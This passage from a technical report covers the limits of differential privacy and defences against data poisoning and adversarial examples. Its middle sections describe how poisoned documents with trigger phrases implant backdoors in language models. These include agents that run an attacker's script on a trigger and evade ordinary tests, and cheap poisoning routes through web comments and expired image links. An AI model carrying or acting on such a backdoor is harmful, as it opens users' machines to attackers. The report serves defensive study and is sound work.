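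The length of the noise vector also grows with the number of parameters, which is one reason to keep a private model small. McKenna and colleagues measured this by training BERT, an older language model, at seven sizes of up to 778 million parameters and with many levels of noise. They then calculated the best use of a given amount of computation and found that the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, for example, the best private model would have about 100 million parameters and the best non-private one about 10 billion.

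Private models also need far more text for their size. A common recommendation for ordinary models is 20 training tokens per parameter, though developers often exceed it to get a small model that is cheap to run. For privacy budgets between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 updates, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. Google trained it on 2,048 of its specialised AI chips.

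More computation eventually stops helping unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well might take text from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations. Without differential privacy, similar resources could produce a model of about 20 billion parameters. A hospital with 50,000 patient files therefore could not train a good language model privately from scratch and would have to start from an existing model.

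The noise affected training considerably even at ε = 1,000, a privacy budget so loose that its guarantee provides no meaningful protection against membership inference. These results came from smaller models of a different type, but a modified version of the method predicted VaultGemma's final training error to within 1%.

### Invented facts and unequal accuracy

A privately trained model that fails to learn a fact may make something up instead of leaving the fact out. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from a title and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2, which OpenAI trained before Wikipedia had articles on these topics, scored 39.1%. Automatic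 checks can be wrong, but in a related experiment with a different language model, human annotators also found more unsupported claims after private training.

Ramesh and colleagues think the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on invented facts to see how many repetitions it needed to learn them. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. VaultGemma did reproduce some text that was probably repeated far less often. This is likely because its much larger dataset and batches reduced the effect of the noise.

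In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for groups with few examples in the training data. One model that identified gender from photographs was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap.

Clipping is part of the cause. Suppose a batch has 990 examples from a large group, which the model already handles well, and 10 from a small group, on which it makes serious errors. The large group's gradients each have a length of 0.5, and the small group's each have a length of 10. Without clipping, the small group contributes 100 of a total length of 595, or 17%. Clipping to a maximum length of 1 leaves the large group's gradients unchanged but reduces the small group's contribution to 10 of 505, or 2%. The noise then obscures the small group's weaker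 signal more easily.

Later work suggests that developers can avoid much of this. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), Berrada and colleagues first trained image classifiers on other data without differential privacy, then used DP-SGD only for the sensitive images. Their private medical classifiers came within a few percentage points of the best non-private ones, and the differences between demographic groups were no larger than in the non-private ones. However, this method does not protect the data used in the first stage. Google's report does not break down VaultGemma's accuracy by dialect or demographic group, so it is unclear whether the model has a similar problem with small groups.

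### Checking the guarantee by experiment

A proof about DP-SGD does not rule out mistakes in the software. If a programmer forgets to clip one part of the gradient, the model trains normally and the privacy accountant still outputs ε = 2, but the guarantee is false. Privacy auditors look for such errors by attacking a model whose training data they control.

The auditor creates artificial records, called canaries, and includes a random selection of them in training. Afterwards he runs membership inference on all of them. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives:

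ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

If the attack flags 6% of the included canaries and 2% of the others, ε must be at least ln 3, or about 1.1, apart from sampling error. If the developer had claimed ε = 0.5, this result would indicate a bug. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library with tools for this kind of test and for clipping, noise and accounting. Google used parts of the library to train VaultGemma, but the published memorisation test on VaultGemma did not estimate ε in this way.

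An audit can show that the true ε is higher than a developer claims, but a low result doesn't prove the claim is correct, because the auditor may have used a poor attack. Results are also often well below the proven limit because the proof covers the most exposed record in the worst possible dataset, whereas most real records resemble many others. The proof also assumes the attacker sees every update during training, while a real attacker sees only the finished model or its answers, after later updates have partly covered the traces of earlier ones.

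That second difference seems to matter a great deal. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr et al., 2023) measured leakage close to the proven limit on ordinary datasets when the auditor could see all the updates, so the proof is not simply too pessimistic. Developers who share updates during training, as some do when training a model across many people's phones, should expect leakage closer to the limit than those who publish only the final model.

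Sample size also limits how large an ε an auditor can establish. If an attack finds every included canary and wrongly flags none of 1,000 that were left out, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The auditor can then conclude only that ε is at least about 5.8. To show by this method that ε was as high as the census figure of 19.61, the auditor would need nearly a billion canaries.

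### Data and attacks outside the guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee covers only the sequences Google used to train it, not its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Google had built the tokenizer earlier, without differential privacy, and reused it for VaultGemma. The tokenizer probably reveals little, since its vocabulary consists mostly of common words and fragments.

The guarantee also doesn't cover anything a user or company supplies later. If a doctor pastes a patient's file into a prompt, the model can repeat it in its answer, and the operator may keep it in a log. An assistant that searches a hospital's records can reveal a record to the wrong person even if it was never in the training data. Access controls have to prevent this. Differential privacy also doesn't stop someone from copying the model's general skills, and Google gives away VaultGemma's parameters.

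A company that trains VaultGemma further on its customers' data has to use DP-SGD again, with a separate privacy budget, to protect those customers. If it instead trains an ordinary model further with DP-SGD, this protects the customers, but the model can still reveal what it memorised during its original training.

Further private training may also add little knowledge to the model. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about recent AI products and related topics. Before this training, 32.9% of its claims about those topics were correct. Ordinary training raised this to 37.7%. Private training gave 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so there was no improvement at the stricter budget.

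## Poisoned training documents

Differential privacy should limit poisoning as well as leaks, but its protection weakens with each planted record, so its usefulness depends on how many records an attack needs. Researchers used to state that number as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens of planted text, so large models looked fairly safe.

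### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, a joint team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the success of a poisoning attack hardly depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received 20 tokens of text per parameter. The other half, which were all of the two smaller sizes, received 10 or 40. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each at random positions.

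Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, and then produce gibberish. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it without first turning the model into a chatbot. They gave each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of its output. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

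The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the attack. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

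The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They also did not establish whether implanting more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

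### Follow-ups in 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The models learned from the poisoned data to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time.

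When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training tokens, or about 500,000 documents, the backdoor survived all the later training. One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on that company's machines. On 92.7% of prompts with such a path, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent did so on 10.5% of prompts. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

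Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string. In a single training run, the agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. A few hundred documents are therefore enough to produce gibberish, but controlling an agent reliably took far more in this experiment.

Later training may remove some kinds of poison better than others. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) biased models towards one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping more of the poison's effect. This may be because Hu and colleagues used a backdoor that gave a fixed response to a trigger, which clean training rarely contradicts,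 whereas a preference between companies affects many ordinary answers.

Several fine-tuning experiments also offer evidence on whether adding clean data weakens a poisoning attack. *SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Clean data mainly helped the attacker, because it taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

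*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found poisoned examples that did nothing alone but implanted a backdoor once the developer added similar clean ones. If every example has both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, the model can learn the behaviour as part of the task, regardless of the trigger. Clean examples of the same task teach it to link the behaviour to the trigger. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), however, doubling the clean data stopped an attack when each update used the whole dataset, but only partly worked with the small batches that developers normally use.

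If an attacker only wants to make a model worse, the damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of general quality roughly follows a power law in the share of corrupted tokens, so adding clean text reduces this kind of damage.

### The guarantee against several records

Differential privacy's limit for several records follows from the limit for one. Suppose an attacker changes k records. Call the clean dataset D₀ and the poisoned one Dₖ, and imagine making the changes one at a time, so that each dataset in the series D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ differs from the next by one record. Leaving δ aside, each step multiplies the probability of any set of outcomes O by at most e^ε:

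Pr[Dₖ gives O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Dₖ₋₁ gives O] ≤ e^(2ε) × Pr[Dₖ₋₂ gives O] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[D₀ gives O]

The table shows the largest factor by which the attacker could raise a probability.

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 490 million |
| 250 | 72 billion | e^500, or about 10^217 |

Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a 1% chance of misreading a certain scan. With differential privacy at ε = 0.1, ten poisoned records could raise that chance to at most 2.7%. At ε = 2, the guarantee would allow 250 poisoned records to raise any non-negligible probability to 100%, so it sets no useful limit.

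A secret backdoor is a more favourable case for the defender, because a clean model is very unlikely to have it by accident. If that chance is one in a billion, the limit at ε = 0.1 holds until about 207 poisoned records. At ε = 2, ten records could raise the chance to 49%, and eleven leave no limit. The contribution from δ also grows with the number of poisoned records k, adding δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the bound. With VaultGemma's values, this term alone exceeds 1 at 13 records. Souly's documents would also count as more than 250 records under VaultGemma's guarantee, because they averaged 1,680 tokens and its records have 1,024.

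An empty guarantee doesn't mean that the attack will succeed. It means that only experiments can determine whether private training still helps.

### Tests of private training

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses the group bound to derive a lower bound on the number of records an attacker must change. It scores a model by how far it is from what the attacker wants. If δ = 0 and the score is never negative, dividing the expected score by τ requires changing at least (ln τ)/ε records. Cutting it to a tenth takes at least 24 records at ε = 0.1, but possibly only two at ε = 2.

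The researchers then attacked simple private models, assuming an attacker who knew all the training data and the learning method. On an artificial dataset of 317 points, with ε = 0.1, changing 10 points had little effect, but the attacks became more effective as the number rose to 100. On data from 310 orthopaedic patients, an attacker who could change up to 100 records, almost a third of the dataset, made a model tend to classify a small cluster of abnormal spines as normal. All the attacks did less damage than the theory allowed, so private training may protect better than it guarantees, or a better attack may exist.

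Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, examined why DP-SGD, the private training method used for VaultGemma, can reduce the effect of poisoning. They found that poisoned examples tend to produce gradients that are longer than those from clean examples and point in different directions. Clipping shortens the long gradients, and noise obscures a consistent push in one direction.

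Their results depended heavily on the attack:

- When the attacker added examples with random wrong labels, equal to 40% of the clean data, an ordinary classifier of clothing images lost 2.8% of its accuracy. Clipping without noise reduced the loss to 1.1%.
- A single crafted record made a model of shopping habits misclassify a chosen customer in 47% of attempts. Tight clipping reduced this to 9%.
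- When the attacker could add several crafted records, he still succeeded more than 94% of the time with clipping. He needed 5.4 records on average instead of about one. Strong noise cut his success rate to 7%, but it also destroyed about three quarters of the model's accuracy.
- Clipping did not help against an attack that added thousands of identical, unrealistic examples. The tighter setting made the damage slightly worse.

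Clipping without noise provides no differential privacy, so the formal guarantee cannot explain the first two results. But an attacker can get around clipping by adding more records that push the model in the same direction.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy is not itself a defence. They trained a model to tell handwritten threes from fives and added five mislabelled copies of one test image. They scored vulnerability so that 0 meant a perfect defence and 1 meant no improvement over ordinary training. A private method that adds noise to the training objective, without clipping gradients, had a median score of 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5, so stricter privacy made the model more likely to misclassify the target image.

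This result does not contradict the group bound, which compares two privately trained models, one with the poison and one without. Oprea and Jagielski compare the private model with an ordinary one, so their score also counts mistakes that the noise causes. The images that were easiest to poison were also the ones that private training most often got wrong. The high scores therefore don't prove that the poison itself worked better, though the cause of a mistake makes no difference to someone who relies on the answer.

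Clipping without noise did better than ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases at three settings, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points. It did worse at the tightest setting. These results and Hong's support the view that clipping, and sometimes noise, provides most of the protection against poisoning. But all three groups tested small models on small datasets. VaultGemma's huge batches and long training might make the protection stronger or weaker.

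### Trimmed losses

In robust training, developers can also try to keep the model from learning from poisoned documents. One approach is to trim the loss, which is the model's error on each training example. The developer trains the model for a while, ranks the examples by loss, drops those with the highest loss (say, the top 5%), and continues with the rest, repeating the ranking as the model improves. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several methods that select reliable examples in this or a similar way.

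Trimming works if the poisoned examples are the hardest for the model to fit. It would probably catch Souly's documents, since no model can learn to predict random tokens, but it would probably miss those of Hu and colleagues, whose most effective poison stated the trigger and the command in ordinary prose, such as in a note about a routine software fix. In Hong's attack with thousands of identical examples, the model fitted the poison first, so trimming early in training could have removed clean examples.

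The developer must also guess how much data to discard. Discarding too little leaves some poison in the training set, while discarding too much removes genuine but unusual examples, such as text in a rare language or scans of a rare disease. Oprea and Jagielski warn that a defence that ignores high-loss points may preserve the model's overall accuracy while harming its performance on such cases.

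### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee against poisoning that holds whatever the poisoned records contain. The developer divides the training set into k parts and trains one model on each. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based only on the record's content, so adding one record cannot move the others to a different part. To classify an input, all k models vote, and the system returns the most common answer.

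An inserted record affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 1,000 models vote 800 to 200. If 299 of the majority switch to the other answer, the original answer still wins 501 to 499. One more switch produces a tie, which the tie-break rule may decide either way. Inserting up to 299 records therefore cannot change the answer. Altering an existing record can move it from one model's training data to another's, which can change two votes, so the guarantee covers only 149 altered records.

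According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors with triggers, provided the trigger would not fool models trained without the poisoned data. But it only guarantees that poisoning won't change the answer, so the answer will still be wrong if models trained on clean data would have got it wrong.

Increasing the number of models, k, lets the system tolerate more poisoned records, up to k/2, but leaves each model less data to learn from. The table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and German road signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of records an attacker can insert or delete with half the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

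| Dataset and training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Clean accuracy of the vote | Records tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

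Ordinary networks score above 99% on MNIST and above 90% on CIFAR-10. Voting therefore lowers accuracy by a few percentage points on MNIST and by at least 20 on CIFAR-10, the harder task, where it tolerates only nine poisoned records. Using more models on CIFAR-10 reduced both accuracy and protection, because weaker models' predictions differ more, which shrinks the voting margin.

Accuracy falls much less if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels. Each model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this variant had 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels.

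A large language model would lose far more. Surviving 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 models, even if they would all agree without the poison. Splitting 260 billion tokens among them would leave about 520 million each, enough for a model with 26 million parameters at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 13 billion parameters in the original. If the developer kept the larger size, each answer would need about 500 times as much computation, and each model would still be trained on only 1/501 of the text.

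Voting also works poorly for text generation. A fact that appears on 20 web pages would be in the training data of at most 20 of the 501 models, and the others could outvote them. Many next words are often reasonable, so the models would split their votes, and a long answer would need a safe margin of votes at every token.

Later work improved the method without removing this difficulty. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on such defences. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn as much as possible from little data. Further large gains would then require models that need less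 data.

### Robust averaging in federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals train copies of a model on their own data and send the parameter changes to a server, which averages them. A malicious participant can send an enormous change and dominate the average. Robust averaging replaces the mean with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median. If five participants send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100 for one parameter, the mean is 20.8 and the median is 1.0.

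Excluding extreme values protects against a few bad participants, but poison can also reach the data of honest ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites an experiment in which an attacker poisoned less than 10% of the training data and spread it across honest participants. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defences meant to catch malicious participants missed it. When small amounts of poison are spread across many participants, there may be no extreme value to exclude.

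### How many poisoned records each method tolerates

| Method | Poisoned records tolerated | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | 10, if the defender accepts a 2.7-fold rise in the probability of a bad outcome | Proof |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | None on the same standard, since one record allows a 7.4-fold rise | Proof |
| Clipping without noise | About 4 on average, in the attack on the model of shopping habits | Experiment |
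| Trimmed losses | Up to the number discarded, but only if the poison has the highest losses | Depends on the attack |
| Partition voting | 299 for a vote of 800 to 200, and 9 for half of CIFAR-10 images | Proof |
| Robust averaging | No fixed number, because it limits participants and not records | Defences of this type failed in one cited experiment |

Partition voting is the only countermeasure with a proof that could cover 250 poisoned documents at a realistic setting, but it is impractical for a large language model. Differential privacy would need ε = 0.004 to limit the factor by which 250 records can change an outcome's probability to 2.7, which is far stricter than VaultGemma's ε of 2. Developers of large models therefore have to keep most poisoned documents out of the training data.

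### What screening and provenance must cover

Screening has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attack needs 250 documents to work, a filter must remove more than 90% of them when the attacker plants 2,500, and more than 99% when the attacker plants 25,000. The filter must also keep most of the legitimate text. It cannot rely on looking for strange strings or scripted conversations, because Hu's poison had neither when the trigger was an ordinary file path.

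Even searching the training data for the unwanted behaviour can miss poisoned documents. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught language models a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data. They used an optimisation method to construct other texts that would lead a model to learn it.

Provenance records, which show where each document came from, need to include more than the website's name. Graf and colleagues examined about 182,000 pages from a public web crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these three rates gives 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments into a training set, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. These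 comments averaged fewer than 40 words, much shorter than Souly's documents, so 250 of them might not be enough.

The filters mostly worked on whole pages, and a planted comment got through about as often as a genuine one. A list of trusted websites would not be enough, because strangers can write on them. Developers would have to separate a page's own text from its comments, or leave the comments out. In Graf's tests, rewriting pages with another model removed gibberish and similar poison, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived.

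Provenance checks must also cover changes made after a dataset is published. Some image datasets contain only web addresses, from which developers download the pictures later. An attacker can buy an expired address and put a different picture there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. The dataset's publisher can guard against such swaps by including a cryptographic fingerprint of each original file, which developers check after downloading. However, harmless changes, such as resizing, also make the check fail.

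Fine-tuning data needs the same care, since contractors often write it and a thousand bad examples may be enough to poison a model. If poisoned data gets through, a developer with good records can find everything else from the same source and return to an earlier model that wasn't trained on it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because a backdoor that opens a machine to an attacker must eventually issue a command.

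## Image classifiers trained on adversarial examples

An attacker needs access to training data to poison a model, but can evade one by altering an input, such as a photograph he uploads. The main defence against evasion is adversarial training, which researchers have tested longest on two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, also used to test partition voting, has 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories.

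Each pixel has red, green and blue values, usually from 0 to 255. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change every value by up to 8, a limit written as 8/255. People rarely notice such a change. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, includes for comparison one ordinary network, which classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and none of the altered ones.

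### The objective and one training step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed adversarial training as one optimisation inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of them, and f_θ(x + δ) is the model's output for the altered image. L is the loss, and E is the average over all images. The inner part of the formula is the attack, a search for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the training, a search for parameters that keep the loss low even under those changes. Ordinary training uses the same formula with δ fixed at zero.

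For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained the model in steps like this:

1. Take a batch of training images and change each one at random within the limit.
2. For every colour value, compute whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 in that direction. If this takes a value more than 8 from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values have moved seven times.
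5. Update the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.

If one colour value in a picture of a horse is 120, the attack must keep it between 112 and 128. The random start puts it at 117. If raising it increases the loss each time, it moves to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then to 128, where it stays. The attack adjusts the picture's other 3,071 values at the same time. Training then updates the model to classify the altered picture as a horse, and the next attack on that picture targets the updated model.

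The method depends on the attack finding something close to the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around a few test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured, but did not prove, that no other attack based on gradients was likely to do much better.

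Adversarial training updates the model on the altered images alone and treats them as fixed, even though the attack that produced them depends on the model's parameters. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" justifies this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result which implies that such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a neural network, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

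An earlier version of adversarial training used attacks with a single large step, which took less compute. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied it to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) and found that it gave robustness to single-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that when the attack could change images more, networks trained this way learned to recognise the narrow set of images it produced and had no robustness to multi-step attacks. Network size also mattered, as some small networks trained against the multi-step attack gave the same answer for every image, although they could learn the task with ordinary training.

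The resulting CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for a similar network with ordinary training. An attacker who had the network's parameters and took 20 steps to alter each image reduced its accuracy to 45.8%. Accuracy fell only to 64.2% when the attacker created the altered images using a separate copy trained in the same robust way, and to about 86% when the copy had ordinary training. Robust training therefore helped most against attackers who could not obtain the model.

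### Results since 2018

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use the model's gradients and some only its outputs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the top entry by best known robust accuracy. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues), presented at a conference in 2025, reported a better result using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The table gives selected results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

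| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| With extra unlabelled photographs, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| With a larger network, 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| With 50 million synthetic images, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

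Clean and robust accuracy rose together, but the gains in robust accuracy later slowed sharply. Even the best model misclassifies a quarter of the test images under attack. Wu's result is also not on the leaderboard, so it has not had the scrutiny that listed models receive. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench* and noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

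Tests on ImageNet usually have a stricter limit of 4/255, because the larger photographs give the attacker about 150,000 values to change. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 78.80% and a robust accuracy of 62.12%. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported a robust accuracy of 71.0% with a billion-parameter model trained on more than a billion web images. The largest earlier models had about 200 million parameters.

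### What more data and computation achieved

Wu and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images to measure the effect of the data. With only real CIFAR-10 photographs, the network had a clean accuracy of 77.16% and a robust accuracy of 56.85%. When 90% of the images were synthetic, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The tests used a weaker attack than AutoAttack, which makes the robust figures slightly high, but by far less than the 17-point difference. A larger network and five times as many passes through the data improved the results further.

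Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the limit of this approach. They trained WideResNets, a common type of image classifier, at eight sizes and on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For perfect synthetic images it has the form:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. A larger model reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but nothing reduces E. The formula showed that earlier researchers had used models too large for their datasets. With the same computing budget as the previous record, a model less than a third as large, trained on more images, did about one percentage point better.

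The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record model. Running them would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion from one type of network, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that more computation alone will not solve the problem.

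Part of the remaining gap comes from invalid test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the record model, and judged that 727 no longer showed their original category clearly enough to be valid. In 39% of those, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, and most of the viewers made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy would be 79.49% instead of 73.71%. Assuming the three people would correctly classify every altered image that the model got right, they would average about 90% on the full test, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people from one team are a small sample, but the images are so small that a change of 8/255 can plausibly turn a blurred deer into a blurred horse.

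*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the other failures, which come from the network itself. The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. The result usually still looked like noise. From many repetitions, they estimated that the images an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one category vary in about 20. The network's "cat" region therefore extends almost everywhere, and any picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust. This is a correlation, and the link to robustness has been derived mathematically only for a simplified shape. Even the most robust networks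 had regions far larger than those of natural images.

### Changes outside the trained limit

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes in S, the set allowed during training, but an attacker can make other changes. Mądry and colleagues tested networks with limits on the size of the change that differed from the one used in training. The networks did as well or better at smaller limits, but the accuracy of their handwritten-digit model dropped sharply just above the training limit. No model can be robust to changes of every size, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square.

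Training a model against many small changes does not directly prepare it for a few large ones. The limit of 8/255 applies to each value separately and is called an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit instead applies to the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With each colour value rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 limit of 2 would let the attacker move four values from one end of the scale to the other if the rest stayed the same.

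Training against one type of attack can give some protection against others. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it beat the best earlier models trained that way by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and about 13 points under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes. Singh, Croce and Hein found that protection carried over better when a network first processed the image through a few small filters instead of immediately cutting it into square patches.

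In these tests, the attacker still edits a digital file. The stickers on the road sign in NIST's taxonomy changed a small area completely, and a photograph from a new angle changes nearly every pixel by a large amount without changing the sign. A robust accuracy of 74% at 8/255 is weak evidence of how a classifier would perform in either case, so a developer has to choose S to match what an attacker could realistically do.

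### Defences that failed under adaptive attack

Many defences of the same period appeared to outperform adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, as defensive distillation had done. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on this effect.

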